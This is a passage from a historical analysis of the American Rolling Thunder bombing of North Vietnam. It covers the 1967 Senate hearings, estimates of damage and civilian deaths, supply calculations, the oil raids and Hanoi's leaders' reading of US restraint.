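His calculation is a fair objection to the claim that Option B would interdict supplies just as well. It does not address the risk of a wider war or the CIA's point that the supply routes had so much spare capacity that the difference might not matter. Brown's other main argument was about bargaining. He thought the northern raids would be very hard to restart once Johnson had stopped them, and Hanoi was offering nothing in return.

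Johnson spent much of June on the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and then on a meeting with Kosygin in New Jersey. By mid-July he had settled on Option C. *The Air War in North Vietnam* considers it very likely that Brown had changed McNamara's advice, mainly because the files contain no other new argument. This is a guess, since nobody has found a record of what McNamara told Johnson.

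Rolling Thunder 57, approved on 20 July, added sixteen fixed targets, all inside the outer circles around Hanoi and Haiphong but none within 10 miles of the centre of Hanoi. McNaughton had told Johnson in a draft that Option A could run at full strength only until September, when the weather would worsen. He did not specify, for any of the options, what action by Hanoi would spare the next target or open it to attack.

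### The Stennis hearings

Johnson's compromise lasted less than three weeks. The Senate Preparedness Subcommittee, chaired by John Stennis, had announced an inquiry in June. Most of its members sympathised with the military and believed that civilian limits were wasting American air power. On 9 August, the day Admiral Sharp opened the testimony, Johnson approved sixteen more fixed targets.

Six of these targets were inside the inner circle around Hanoi: the power plant again, three railway yards and two bridges. The other ten were in the strip along the Chinese border, and the closest was eight miles from China. On 11 August American aircraft brought down two spans of the Paul Doumer Bridge, the main rail and road crossing between Hanoi and Haiphong. On 20 August they flew 209 sorties, the most on any day of the war so far.

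*The Air War in North Vietnam* calls the timing "surely no coincidence". This is an inference, but a strong one, because Johnson had kept the inner circle closed in July and then opened part of it on the morning his commanders began complaining to senators about such limits. No comparable change in North Vietnam's behaviour explains the decision.

The generals and admirals told the subcommittee that without the bombing, North Vietnam could have doubled its forces in the South, and the United States would have needed up to 800,000 more troops and another 75 billion dollars to hold them off. They also said the bombing would have achieved much more if civilians had not stretched it out over time, because the slow pace let the North Vietnamese build air defences, stockpile supplies and disperse their oil.

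McNamara testified last, on 25 August. He said the current list had 427 targets, of which the Joint Chiefs had recommended attacking 359 and Johnson had authorised 302. Of the 57 recommended but not yet authorised, the Chiefs themselves thought seven had little value. Nine were small oil sites, 25 were lesser targets in populated and heavily defended areas, and four were more important targets in such areas. The rest were three ports, four airfields and five targets near China.

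These figures show that Johnson was no longer holding back very much, but they do not measure the delay that the generals objected to, because they count a target approved in the first month of the campaign the same as one approved two weeks before the hearing.

McNamara made a stronger argument when he said that nothing in the past behaviour of North Vietnam's leaders suggested that bombing could bring them to the negotiating table. He thought their willingness to continue depended on how the ground war was going. But he was defending the limits by arguing that more bombing would do little good, so the senators could reasonably wonder why pilots should die for the bombing he did support. He answered that it made infiltration harder and more expensive.

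In its report of 31 August, the subcommittee sided with the military on almost everything and condemned the "doctrine of 'gradualism'". It relied heavily on the professional witnesses' agreement with each other. This was weaker evidence than the senators supposed, because nearly all the witnesses were responsible for the air war and had been asking to expand it for years. McNamara was the only witness on the other side, although the CIA had told him in June that none of the options would work.

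Johnson told reporters on 1 September that his advisers were not divided. On 10 September he had American aircraft attack the port of Cam Pha, although McNamara had specifically argued against attacking it in his testimony. News of McNamara's resignation leaked in November.

Meanwhile, Johnson was trying to reach Hanoi through French and American academics in Paris. To help this effort, he suspended attacks within 10 miles of Hanoi from 24 August, about two weeks after he had allowed them under pressure from the Senate. In September he extended the suspension indefinitely.

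The attack on Phuc Yen fits the theory better. On 29 September, in a speech in San Antonio, Johnson offered to stop the bombing if this would lead to productive talks and Hanoi did not take advantage of it. North Vietnam's foreign minister rejected the offer in an interview published on 20 October. Johnson authorised the raid on Phuc Yen on 23 October, and bombers attacked the airfield on 25 October, soon enough that Hanoi might well have seen the connection. But Sharp had been asking to hit the airfield since July 1966, and only a diplomatic visit to Hanoi had stopped a raid in September, so it is uncertain whether a softer reply from Hanoi would have spared it for long.

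Johnson later authorised most of the 57 targets McNamara had listed for the senators, but he kept some limits. On 9 November he and his advisers refused Wheeler's request to shrink the inner circles to 3 nautical miles at Hanoi and 1.5 at Haiphong. Vance and the CIA had concluded in June that the Americans had struck everything worth striking except the ports, though Wheeler disagreed. If Vance and the CIA were right, Johnson had little left to threaten short of a much more dangerous war.

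### The cutback and the talks

At the end of January 1968 the communists launched the Tet offensive, attacking all the major towns and cities in South Vietnam and entering the grounds of the American embassy. The Joint Chiefs cited the offensive when they again asked to shrink the inner circles. Paul Warnke, who had succeeded McNaughton at the Pentagon, objected because of the danger to civilians, and the request failed. Johnson did let the bombers return to Haiphong after a month's absence, but the offensive, the communists' largest of the war so far, led to less escalation in the North than a Senate hearing had.

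Within two months Johnson was reducing the bombing. In late February Wheeler returned from Saigon with a request for about 200,000 more troops, and Johnson asked Clark Clifford, his new Secretary of Defense, to review the whole policy. Clifford's group could not agree about the bombing. The draft it sent Johnson on 4 March contained the Joint Chiefs' plan to escalate the bombing and a civilian plan to hold it steady. Clifford apparently also suggested stopping the raids north of the 20th parallel.

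The next day Rusk had a draft announcement of such a halt ready. The timing was justified on the grounds that bad weather was about to cover much of North Vietnam anyway, and the draft's rationale included no prediction that negotiations would follow. In March, Senator Eugene McCarthy, who opposed the war, came close to beating Johnson in the New Hampshire primary, and Robert Kennedy entered the presidential race. A group of respected former officials advised against further escalation and wanted a greater effort to start talks.

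On 31 March Johnson announced the partial halt on television, and ended by saying he would not run for re-election. The new limit was close to Option B, which he had passed over the previous summer. The day before the announcement, the State Department had told its ambassadors that Hanoi would probably not respond.

On 3 April Hanoi said it would send representatives to discuss a complete end to the bombing, and talks opened in Paris in May. On 31 October Johnson announced that all bombing of North Vietnam would stop. By then Hanoi had accepted that the Saigon government could take part in the talks. The Americans also believed they had an understanding that North Vietnam would respect the demilitarised zone along the border and would not attack the South's large cities.

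A supporter of the bombing could argue that it finally worked, since after three years of raids Hanoi agreed to talk within days of an offer. This argument has some merit. McNamara and others had always seen the bombing partly as a bargaining chip, and Johnson did get something for it. Hanoi began talking before the bombing had completely stopped, although in 1967 Ho had insisted on a complete halt first, and it later accepted Saigon's presence at the table.

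But Hanoi conceded much less than Washington had first demanded. In 1965 Washington wanted Hanoi to stop sending men and supplies south and to end the insurgency. In 1968 the North Vietnamese kept their army in the South and agreed to discuss how the United States would stop bombing them. By October they had the full halt they wanted. The negotiators did not reach a settlement until January 1973, after four more years of war and another bombing campaign.

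The Tet offensive also makes the effect of the bombing very hard to isolate. The communists had suffered heavy losses and American politics had been shaken, either of which could have made talks more attractive to Hanoi. The CIA had anticipated such influences in June 1967, when it told McNamara that Hanoi's reaction to a cutback in the bombing would depend on the military outlook in the South and on whether negotiating seemed likely to bring success closer.

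The order of events gives little support to the claim that bomb damage forced Hanoi into the Paris talks. In October 1967, soon after the heaviest day of bombing so far, Hanoi rejected an offer to stop the raids in exchange for productive talks. It agreed to send diplomats the following April, after Johnson had stopped the bombing of most of North Vietnam's industry and both its main cities.

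## What did the bombing destroy, and how did North Vietnam adapt?

By the time Hanoi sent diplomats to Paris in 1968, American aircraft had wrecked much of what the Joint Chiefs wanted to hit. North Vietnam had lost more than half of its oil storage, power plants and major bridges, according to Sharp and Westmoreland's official account from that year, whose figures Clodfelter repeats in *The Air Wars in Vietnam*. Yet during the same years it sent more soldiers south and imported more goods, and according to Clodfelter its national output rose every year.

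### Wreckage and what it was worth

| Loss | Estimate | Origin | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil storage | 65 per cent of capacity | Sharp and Westmoreland | North Vietnam had moved much of its oil into drums |
| Power plants | 59 per cent | Sharp and Westmoreland | The country may not have needed all of them |
| Major bridges | 55 per cent | Sharp and Westmoreland | Ferries, fords and bypasses replaced many |
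| Vehicles | 9,821 | Sharp and Westmoreland | Probably depended heavily on pilots' reports |
| Railway wagons | 1,966 | Sharp and Westmoreland | Other counts include damaged wagons |
| Civilians killed | About 52,000 | US government review, 1969 | Much higher than early CIA figures suggest |
| Total losses | $770 million | US estimates, January 1969 | Mixes lost buildings, military equipment and lost production |

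Sharp and Westmoreland had commanded the forces fighting the war, so they were not neutral. Photographs could confirm that a bridge had fallen, but claims about trucks hit on forest roads at night were much harder to check. The railway figures also depend heavily on what is counted. Rolling Thunder Remembered's *Ripple Salvo… #291… BDA for Rolling Thunder 1966* quotes an official damage assessment that counts over 2,000 pieces of railway stock hit by the end of 1966, already more than Sharp and Westmoreland's total for the whole campaign. The higher figure includes wagons that were only damaged.

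The 1969 review was National Security Study Memorandum 1, in which the new Nixon administration asked several departments the same questions about the war. Robert Biles drew on it and the Pentagon Papers for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972). The committee's chairman, William Fulbright, opposed the bombing, but most of Biles's evidence came from the government's own analysts.

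North Vietnam had little industry to lose. Modern industry produced about 12 per cent of a national output of $1.6 billion in 1965, or roughly $190 million. The Joint Chiefs' first target list had only eight industrial installations. By the end of 1965 they had lowered their standards and found 24, but 18 of these were power plants. North Vietnam made little effort to repair its damaged power stations, evidently because it had capacity to spare.

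Clodfelter gives no figures for the growth in national output, and other evidence is less favorable. CIA papers filed as *Civilian Casualties Resulting from Rolling Thunder Program in North Vietnam* (1967) estimated that seaborne exports fell from 1.7 million tons in 1965 to 1.15 million in 1966. The CIA also put the spring rice crop of 1966 at least 200,000 tons below the recent average, and blamed both the weather and the bombing. But imports rose from roughly 930,000 tons in 1965 to about 1.5 million in 1966. The 1969 review concluded that the total supply of goods had increased while individuals lived worse, with rationed food and few consumer goods. This is plausible because North Vietnam was importing heavily and using much of what it imported for the war.

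### What a dollar of damage cost

In *The Effectiveness of the Rolling Thunder Program in North Vietnam*, a memorandum sent to Johnson in November 1966 and since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the CIA estimated that the bombing did $65 million in damage in 1965 and $95 million in the first nine months of 1966. The United States spent $6.80 for each dollar of damage in the first period and $8.70 in the second, or about $1.27 billion to do $160 million in damage.

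The cost rose because pilots were running out of good fixed targets outside the protected areas and flew more armed reconnaissance in the south of the country, where there was little of value to hit. Military damage fell from $32.5 million in 1965 to $19.1 million in all of 1966, although the Americans dropped far more bombs.

The ratio of $8.70 spent for each dollar of damage understates the American cost, because the CIA's *The Effectiveness of the Air Campaign Against North Vietnam* counted only direct operating costs, such as lost aircraft. But the United States could afford to spend much more than North Vietnam could afford to lose. The damage of those nine months in 1966 equalled about 6 per cent of North Vietnam's annual output, while the American bill was roughly 0.1 per cent of America's. Spending at that ratio might therefore have been reasonable if North Vietnam had to bear the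 loss.

Soviet and Chinese aid spared North Vietnam most of the cost of the bombing. The CIA valued this aid in 1965 and 1966 at about five times the bomb damage. In January 1969 the estimates were $3 billion of aid and $770 million of losses, still almost four to one. Much of the aid was weapons that North Vietnam used up in the war, so the country hadn't grown rich. But the losses alone gave its leaders little economic reason to stop.

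CIA analysts thought that attacks on the richer targets in the north would do more damage and leave North Vietnam less able to recover, so they did not take the ratio as a reason to reduce the bombing. Later figures support their expectation of more damage, which averaged about $9 million a month in 1966 and $17 million a month from January to May 1967, when Johnson was opening power plants, factories and airfields to attack. The CIA still doubted that more damage would change Hanoi's policy.

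Staff officers working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to this way of judging the campaign because the statistics did not measure how far the communists' stockpiles had run down, how badly the bombing had disrupted life in the North, or what people there really felt. Such effects, they argued, might not appear for months or even years. They were right about what the statistics missed. *Air Power and Limited War* (Clodfelter, 1987) notes that American historians did not have access to the archives of North Vietnam's leadership, which would be the best evidence. But effects that nobody could yet observe were a poor reason to expect success, since anyone could make the same argument for any bombing campaign.

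### How many civilians died?

The estimate of 52,000 civilian deaths comes from the 1969 review. North Vietnam had about 18 million people, so this would be roughly one in 350.

The CIA's earlier figures were much lower. Analysts estimated that the bombing had killed or injured about 29,000 people through September 1966, including 18,000 civilians. Lacking a full count, they found that about 40 per cent of the casualties in cases with hard evidence had died, and applied that share to the rest of 1966. They counted truck drivers, boat crews and the gangs who repaired roads and railways as civilians. Armed reconnaissance caused 93 per cent of all casualties in 1966, so most victims were probably hit near a transport route.

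If 40 per cent is right for the whole period, about 7,200 civilians died in the first nineteen months. To reach 52,000, another 45,000 must have died in the remaining twenty-five months. On the CIA's sortie figures and Cox's total for the campaign, deaths would have risen from about 8 to about 20 per hundred attack sorties. Pilots attacked closer to the cities in 1967, which could explain part of the increase. But the two estimates probably used different methods, and 52,000 is best treated as a rough figure.

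The CIA also tried to estimate how many of the victims had no part in the war effort. North Vietnam had said that 37 per cent of the casualties at Nam Dinh, a heavily bombed town, were women, children and old people. CIA analysts treated this as an upper limit for the whole country because they assumed propagandists would claim the highest figure they could.

This reasoning is weak because Hanoi did not always claim as many casualties as it could have. In May 1966 it told the Red Cross of only 239 civilian casualties since the end of January, while the CIA estimated 11,900 for January to September. The Nam Dinh figure also leaves out working-age men who had nothing to do with the war.

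### Thirty-four tons a day

The best argument that bombing could not cut off the war in the South is that the communist forces there needed few supplies from outside. Clodfelter puts these forces at about 300,000 in August 1967, including 55,000 North Vietnamese soldiers. Their battalions fought on average one day in thirty. Together they needed about 380 tons of supplies a day, but they found most of this, especially food, in South Vietnam. Only 34 tons a day, mostly ammunition, had to come from elsewhere.

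Clodfelter says seven two-and-a-half-ton trucks could carry this load, but each would have to carry almost five tons, nearly twice its rated load. At the rated load it would take fourteen trucks, which is within the range of 10 to 15 a day that the CIA and the Defense Secretary's office gave in the 1969 review. The load is tiny compared with the 5,700 tons North Vietnam imported each day.

The bombers also destroyed supplies on the way, mainly in Laos, where the United States ran separate air campaigns. The military and the civilian analysts agreed in 1969 that these attacks destroyed between 20 and 35 per cent of the supplies moving through Laos. To find how much North Vietnam had to send, divide the amount needed by the share that got through:

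tons sent = tons needed ÷ (1 − share lost)

| Daily need from outside | Share lost | Tons sent | Trucks at 2.5 tons | Share of 5,700 tons imported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 tons | None | 34 | 14 | 0.6 per cent |
| 34 tons | 35 per cent | 52 | 21 | 0.9 per cent |
| 100 tons (invented) | 35 per cent | 154 | 62 | 2.7 per cent |
| 380 tons (everything) | 35 per cent | 585 | 234 | 10.3 per cent |

The main objection is that the need rose above 34 tons. Clodfelter's supply figure comes from an Air Force study of May 1966, but he pairs it with troop numbers from August 1967. *The Vietnamese Communists' Will to Persist* (CIA, 1966) counted at least 38,000 North Vietnamese soldiers in the South by the middle of 1966, and that number had grown by almost half by August 1967. Regular units used more ammunition than guerrillas did and could not live off the villages as easily. American intelligence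 had predicted in July 1965 that sending more of them would substantially increase the supplies needed. The drivers, labourers and gunners along the trail also needed food.

The objection is sound, but only a very large increase in need would change the result. Even if the need had tripled to 100 tons, North Vietnam would have had to send less than 3 per cent of its imports. In 1969 the civilian analysts thought North Vietnam was using less than 15 per cent of the available road capacity, so traffic on those roads could have grown more than sixfold. Heavy fighting, such as the Tet offensive, needed far more supplies than an average day, but the communists had stockpiled in advance.

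The last row of the table shows the case that might have caused serious trouble. The CIA's *The Role of Airstrikes in Attaining US Objectives in North Vietnam* judges that if the communists lost their sources inside South Vietnam, their needs would rise enough to strain the overland routes. Removing those sources was mostly a job for troops and officials in the South.

By these figures, closing the ports would not have solved the problem. The Defense Department expected unrestricted bombing and mining to cut import capacity from 17,200 tons a day to 7,200, which was still 1,500 tons more than actual imports. The CIA's total for 1966 works out at about 4,100 tons a day, so either imports had risen by early 1967 or the two estimates covered different goods. The military command in Saigon and the Joint Chiefs disagreed. In 1969 they still believed that closing the sea routes and vigorously attacking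 the roads through Laos and Cambodia would leave North Vietnam unable to continue.

In August 1965, the Joint Chiefs wrote that the amount the communists sent south was "primarily a function of their own choosing". This view fits the CIA's estimate that about three times as many men went south in 1966 as in 1965, despite much heavier bombing.

The three southern bombing zones had taken about 70 per cent of all attack sorties since January 1966, according to a June 1967 CIA memorandum hosted by The Black Vault (1967), a website of declassified documents. Even after these attacks, North Vietnam could move more men and supplies than when the bombing started. The generals told the Senate that it could have sent even more without the bombing, and nobody can rule that out.

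### The oil campaign of 1966

The oil raids were the best test of whether bombing a well-chosen target could succeed where bombing roads had failed. North Vietnam had no oil wells or refineries, and nearly all its fuel came from the Soviet Union through Haiphong, the only port where large tankers could easily unload. Thirteen sites held 97 per cent of the country's fuel storage capacity, and American aircraft had hit four of them by November 1965.

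That month, the Joint Chiefs predicted that destroying the oil system would hurt North Vietnam's ability to move war supplies more than attacking any other single set of targets. Trucks carried much of the material going south, and North Vietnam was importing more of them. The Chiefs also judged that the oil system would recover very poorly from an attack.

Biles found no sign that any of the major intelligence agencies expected bombing to reduce Hanoi's support for the war in the South. The most hopeful analysts thought it might cap that support if the Americans also attacked industry around Hanoi and mined the harbours. Biles thinks the agencies tended to adjust their estimates as pressure for heavier bombing grew. Even so, the CIA warned three weeks before the raids that losing the large depots would not by itself stop Hanoi from supporting essential war activities.

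The raids began on 29 June and at first seemed to work. In July McNamara told Sharp that Johnson wanted the "strangulation" of the oil system to take priority over everything else. According to *The Air War in North Vietnam*, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated on 1 August that the bombers had destroyed 70 per cent of the large bulk storage but only 7 per cent of the dispersed storage.

North Vietnam had been moving its fuel out of the big tanks for months. The assessment quoted by Rolling Thunder Remembered dates this dispersal to shortly after the bombing pause that began in December 1965, and says the new sites were much harder to find. The North Vietnamese had good reason to expect the raids, because American aircraft had burned almost a quarter of their oil supply in August 1964, in retaliation for the Gulf of Tonkin incident, and had hit other depots since.

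New fuel also kept arriving. Tankers anchored offshore and unloaded into barges, and a growing share of the oil came in drums, which workers could hide along roads and in villages. North Vietnam imported about 200,000 tons by sea in 1966, or roughly 550 tons a day. If all of it had come in 200-litre drums, workers would have handled about 3,400 a day. That would have been hard work, but North Vietnam had enough labour to do it, since it could put hundreds of thousands of people on road repairs. The trucks going south probably needed only a small part of this fuel.

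On 4 September the Americans stopped giving oil first priority as a bombing target. Eight days later, the intelligence agencies reported that they could find no shortage. At the end of the month, one estimate was that North Vietnam had enough oil for up to four months at its normal rate of use. The CIA wrote more cautiously in January 1967 that stocks had not dropped below sixty days' supply since the beginning of September. Neither figure suggests that the army was about to run out.

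The Joint Chiefs were right about the oil tanks, but they overestimated how much North Vietnam depended on them and underestimated how quickly people would improvise. Hanoi also used the raids to get more help from the Soviet Union and China. The Pentagon Papers call the attack on oil the last major escalation that McNamara recommended. In January 1967 he told senators that no bombing he could contemplate would significantly reduce the flow of men and supplies to the South.

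### What the JASON scientists found

McNamara had also received an outside opinion from JASON, a group of leading scientists who advised the government through the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for the Pentagon. On 29 August 1966, near the end of the oil campaign, a special group of JASON scientists submitted four reports on the war. The Pentagon Papers describe their influence on McNamara as "powerful and perhaps decisive".

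The scientists compared the government's early plans with later intelligence reports, and drew on historical and social research into how societies respond to attack. They gathered no new evidence in North Vietnam. They concluded that the planners had overestimated how much the raids would persuade and disrupt, and had underestimated how tenacious the North Vietnamese were and how fast they could recover. The intelligence reports of 1966 described many repairs and other countermeasures that the early plans had barely mentioned.

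They explained this by arguing that a direct attack on a society tends to strengthen it, because people support their government more, become more determined to fight, and learn to protect and repair what they need. Parts of this fit North Vietnam very well, especially the point about repairs. The claim about popular support is harder to accept in full, because the CIA saw signs in late 1967 and 1968 that morale was wavering, though not enough to affect policy. Oleg Hoeffding, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued more narrowly in 1966 that the raids were mild enough for North Vietnam to endure, while still causing bloodshed it could exploit. He called them "a near-ideal mix of intended restraint and accidental gore".

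The scientists also proposed an anti-infiltration barrier across northern South Vietnam and Laos, which Sharp ridiculed. Offering an alternative may have given them some reason to stress how poorly the bombing had worked, but the CIA, which had no such plan to promote, had reached similar conclusions.

A second JASON study, finished in December 1967, was even more negative. It found that the bombing had "no measurable effect" on Hanoi's ability to support military operations in the South. According to the study, North Vietnam had become a stronger military power than before the bombing, largely because of aid, and its remaining economy could better withstand attack.

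### What the slow pace made possible

Graduated pressure probably helped North Vietnam's air defences more than its other adaptations. The first missile site appeared only after the bombing had begun, but by August 1967 North Vietnam had about 200 sites, 7,000 anti-aircraft guns and 80 MiG fighters. Crews built some of the early sites while the United States was refraining from attacking them. The Soviet Union would probably have sent missiles in response to any long campaign, but it needed months to get them working.

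The risk per flight did not rise steadily as the defences grew. The CIA calculated that the American loss rate in 1966 was 58 per cent of the 1965 rate, perhaps partly because so many pilots were flying over the lightly defended southern part of North Vietnam. Clodfelter gives 326 aircraft lost over the North in 1967 and 921 in the whole campaign, or about three for every thousand attack sorties.

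The slow pace also gave North Vietnam time to disperse its oil. In 1965, more of its stock would still have been in the big tanks, although it could have imported fuel in drums and unloaded tankers into barges whenever the raids came. Earlier strikes might or might not have made a difference to the war.

The gradual pace of the bombing did much less to help North Vietnam make repairs. Crews built bypasses around bottlenecks and replaced bridges with fords, ferries and temporary crossings. They kept workers and materials beside important routes so that repairs could start quickly. Drivers travelled at night and in bad weather. In March 1966 the CIA estimated that bombers would have to hit the southern roads every three days to keep them closed. The CIA's *An Appraisal of the Bombing of North Vietnam Through 16 February 1967* (1967) described the latest damage to the railways as severe but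 temporary. A faster campaign would have done more damage at once, but crews could still have repaired it.

The bombing's largest measurable burden on North Vietnam was the labour needed to cope with it. In late 1966 the CIA counted about 220,000 people working full time and 100,000 part time on repair, reconstruction and dispersal, along with 70,000 soldiers on air defence. By 1968 the number of civilians repairing damage may have reached 475,000 to 600,000, or about 3 per cent of the population. This work took skilled people and farm workers away from jobs where the country needed them.

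But North Vietnam did not run out of people. The Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office estimated that population growth met 90 per cent of the extra demand for manpower. The destruction of industry freed 33,000 workers. Evacuating the cities broke up families and made daily life harder, but it also freed 48,000 women to work on roads and bridges. Chinese labourers also did some of the repairs. The army drafted about 80 per cent of the fit young men who came of age in 1965 and 1966, but the CIA thought it might need only half of those reaching draft age in 1967, unless losses in the South rose sharply or the bombing changed.

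Foreign aid would have come at almost any pace of bombing because China and the Soviet Union were rivals. The 1966 JASON study points out that increased Soviet support made North Vietnam less dependent on China. American restraint may have changed the kind of aid, though. In 1966 the CIA noticed that a large share of the imports was machinery and equipment, and thought North Vietnam's allies were more willing to send it because most of the country's modern industry was still safe from attack. Heavier bombing might have discouraged the allies from replacing factories, but it could not have stopped them from making weapons and ammunition.

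## Did Hanoi read the restraint as weakness?

Soviet and Chinese aid helped North Vietnam bear the damage it had already suffered. But graduated pressure was supposed to work through the threat of further damage, so it depended on how Hanoi's leaders interpreted the American decision to spare some targets. A common criticism is that they saw this restraint as weakness.

Hanoi's leaders did think the United States would tire of a long war, but they seem to have got that idea mainly from American politics and the fighting in the South, and very little from the limits on the bombing. They expected the raids to get worse and refused American terms anyway.

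### Four ways to read a limited attack

The simple calculation behind graduated pressure is that a government yields if p × D > V, where p is the chance that the attacker will carry out the rest of the threat, D is the damage still threatened, and V is the value of fighting on. The government must also believe that yielding would end the attacks. Hanoi could have understood the bombing in at least four ways, each of which would have given it a different reason not to yield.

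| How Hanoi saw the bombing | Why the pressure fails | What the evidence should show |
|---|---|---|
| The Americans hold back because their will is weak | p is too low | Leaders point to the spared targets as proof and do little to prepare for attacks on Hanoi |
| The bombing is plain aggression and its limits mean nothing | Yielding would not end the attacks | Leaders ignore the limits and treat offers of talks as tricks |
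| The limits are real, but the South matters more | V is larger than D | Leaders can explain the limits, expect worse, and still refuse |
| The message is too confused to read | Nobody in Hanoi knows what would end the attacks | Leaders ask what the Americans want, or disagree about it |

Hanoi's refusal to give in fits all four, so it can't settle the question. The useful evidence is what the leaders told each other in private and what they did when the bombing suddenly stopped or came closer.

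### What Le Duan told his own side

Le Duan, First Secretary of the ruling communist party, the Vietnamese Workers' Party, was the most powerful man in North Vietnam. In November 1965, eight months into the bombing, he wrote to the party's leaders in the South. Le Duan (1965), in *Thu Vao Nam [Letters to the South]*, told them that the Americans had "failed heavily in the sabotage of the North", and that this was one reason they were now sending so many soldiers. He warned that the United States "may raise the level of attacks further", but said the North would defeat the bombing however bad the damage became.

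The letter fills more than forty pages in the Vietnamese edition, but he gave the bombing of the North only a few sentences. He didn't mention the factories the Americans had spared or the closed areas around Hanoi and Haiphong. He wrote mostly about how to fight in the South, where he wanted to kill about 10,000 Americans the following spring and summer and at least 40,000 to 50,000 over the next few years.

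Le Duan had a clear explanation for why the Americans were holding back. He thought an invasion of the North was possible but unlikely, because the United States was "hesitant to face our forces in the North and the whole socialist faction". He also thought the Americans feared isolation abroad and had to cope with a growing anti-war movement at home. He expected them eventually to accept a moderate failure to avoid a heavier defeat.

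This is close to Johnson's actual reasons for restraint, so Hanoi understood the limits at least in part. But Le Duan thought circumstances had forced them on the Americans, and did not see them as a message to North Vietnam. If he believed that fear of a wider war was holding the Americans back, he could learn little from their restraint about what they would do if he refused their terms.

He saw American offers of talks as a sign of weakness, writing that American troops were "losing to the extent that they start talking about negotiations". But he did not think the Americans were about to leave. He thought the arrival of their troops showed that they were "more determined in clinging to the South", and he discussed what to do if they sent half a million men. He also expected wider bombing to turn more Americans and foreigners against the war, so even escalation had some political benefit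 for Hanoi.

Le Duan was writing to men who were about to face a large American army, so he had good reason to sound confident. But the letter isn't simply propaganda, since he also complained in it that his forces had failed to hold their mountain bases and often had to retreat after a successful attack because they had kept no reserves.

The following month he spoke to a plenum, or full meeting, of the party's Central Committee. In *Speech Given by Party First Secretary Le Duan to the 12th Plenum*, Le Duan (1965) ruled out talks with the United States until Hanoi had made the South Vietnamese army disintegrate and "crushed the American imperialist will to commit aggression". He called this very secret and said the party had not yet told its communist allies.

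Le Duan wanted to do enough damage that Washington would accept Hanoi's conditions, but he was not asking to destroy the whole American army. Each government was therefore trying to break the other's will with limited means, and he thought his side was winning.

Le Duan also left room for talks before victory was in sight. He said Hanoi might talk while it fought when the moment was right, with the aim of "restricting our opponent's military actions", winning sympathy abroad and hiding its own intentions. That moment would come after bigger battlefield victories and once the communist countries had agreed on the idea. The published translation covers only the parts of the speech on negotiations and foreign relations, so the lack of any discussion of spared targets is weaker evidence here than in the letter.

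The party's formal resolutions that year also suggest the leaders took the threat seriously. At its meeting of 25 to 27 March 1965, less than four weeks after the first Rolling Thunder raid, the Party Central Committee (1965) resolved to protect the North and "repel the enemy plan to widen the war". The committee assumed the Americans had such a plan. In December, the Party Central Committee (1965) called for "relying primarily on our own strength" while seeking as much foreign help as possible.

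Foreign diplomats heard much the same. Pierre Asselin, a historian of North Vietnam's diplomacy, has compared party documents with reports from British, French and Bulgarian archives. His *We Don't Want a Munich* reports that in May 1965 North Vietnamese diplomats in Beijing said their leaders knew Hanoi "would probably be attacked and destroyed" but would not surrender even then. In June the Indonesian ambassador in Hanoi said the leaders would sacrifice the city if necessary.

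Diplomats under threat have reason to say such things whether or not they believe them. North Vietnam's actions at home are better evidence. In *Vietnam North* (1966), Wilfred Burchett insists that "Prepare for the worst" was more than a slogan and describes a reorganisation of the country's life. Burchett was an Australian journalist who sympathised with Hanoi, but American analysts also reported that the North Vietnamese were evacuating the cities and dispersing their oil. A government might do some of this expensive and unpleasant work as insurance against an unlikely attack, but it is hard to believe that the leaders thought Johnson was simply bluffing.

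### The men who had to be persuaded

North Vietnamese leaders disagreed about how much the South mattered. American planners assumed that Hanoi most valued its new industry. *Hanoi's War* (Nguyen, 2012) describes a split in the party in the late 1950s over whether to put developing the North or the struggle in the South first. The "North-firsters" wanted to build a socialist economy in the North and hoped it would eventually defeat the South through competition. The "South-firsters" wanted to use the North's resources to support an armed uprising.

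Le Duan led the South-firsters together with Le Duc Tho, who ran the party's organisation. Both men had spent much of the war against France in the Mekong Delta. In January 1955, with the border between North and South about to close, Le Duan boarded a ship for Hanoi in front of international observers, then slipped off it that night in a canoe to stay in the South. Nguyen thinks the premier, Pham Van Dong, the army's commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, and probably Ho Chi Minh were closer to the other side. She warns that this is an estimate because the party has not opened its archives.

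By 1965, according to Asselin, Le Duan and his supporters controlled the Politburo, the party's highest committee, while Ho and Giap had largely ceremonial roles. Ho was still the North Vietnamese leader Americans knew best, and Johnson addressed his February 1967 letter to Ho.

If this is right, the Americans were threatening the achievements that mattered most to the faction that had lost. A government of North-firsters might have given up the war to save its factories, as the planners hoped, but men who had built their careers on the war in the South were much less likely to do so. Economic development remained a priority for them after the bombing began, but it came second to the war.

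Past negotiations also made Hanoi's leaders unlikely to welcome American offers. They believed that the 1954 Geneva accords had wasted a victory over France, left the country divided and exposed their comrades in the South to near destruction. The collapse of the 1962 agreement on Laos confirmed this view. In April 1965, Dong told a French diplomat that Hanoi did not want "a Munich", a dishonourable settlement that avoided war only temporarily.

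Asselin concludes that there was probably no "lost chance" for peace between 1965 and 1968. He explains Hanoi's refusal mainly by ideology and the memory of Geneva. He also cites the historian Douglas Pike, who argued that Hanoi's goal was hard to compromise on because unification, unlike territory, cannot be divided between two sides. Both explanations can be true, and either would make V very large.

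Not everyone in the party agreed with Le Duan. In April 1965 an East German diplomat reported that some Vietnamese officials were starting to rethink their opposition to talks, though he linked this to discussions with allied parties as well as to their difficult situation. In 1967 and 1968 the leaders purged officials they accused of being too close to the Soviet position. Bombing may therefore have made some officials in Hanoi more open to talks, but not the ones who made the decisions.

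The damage worried North Vietnam's leaders. According to Asselin, by 1967 the bombing was holding back the economy, rice was short, and the party feared "counterrevolutionary" feeling in the North. The leaders apparently felt the pressure the Americans intended, but they responded by seeking a decisive victory in the South, which led to the Tet offensive.

### Two pauses, two refusals

Johnson stopped the bombing twice in the first year, partly to see whether Hanoi would respond. The pause of May 1965 lasted about five days, and he did not announce it in advance. The Pentagon Papers reproduce the note he tried to send to Hanoi. In it, the Americans said they would watch for a significant drop in attacks in South Vietnam. They acknowledged that Hanoi might mistake the pause for weakness, and warned that if it did, they would have to show their determination more clearly than before.

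The British consulate in Hanoi delivered an American note to the Foreign Ministry, which, according to Asselin, returned it within hours without a reply or explanation. The American ambassador in Moscow also tried to approach the North Vietnamese embassy there, which "categorically refused" contact.

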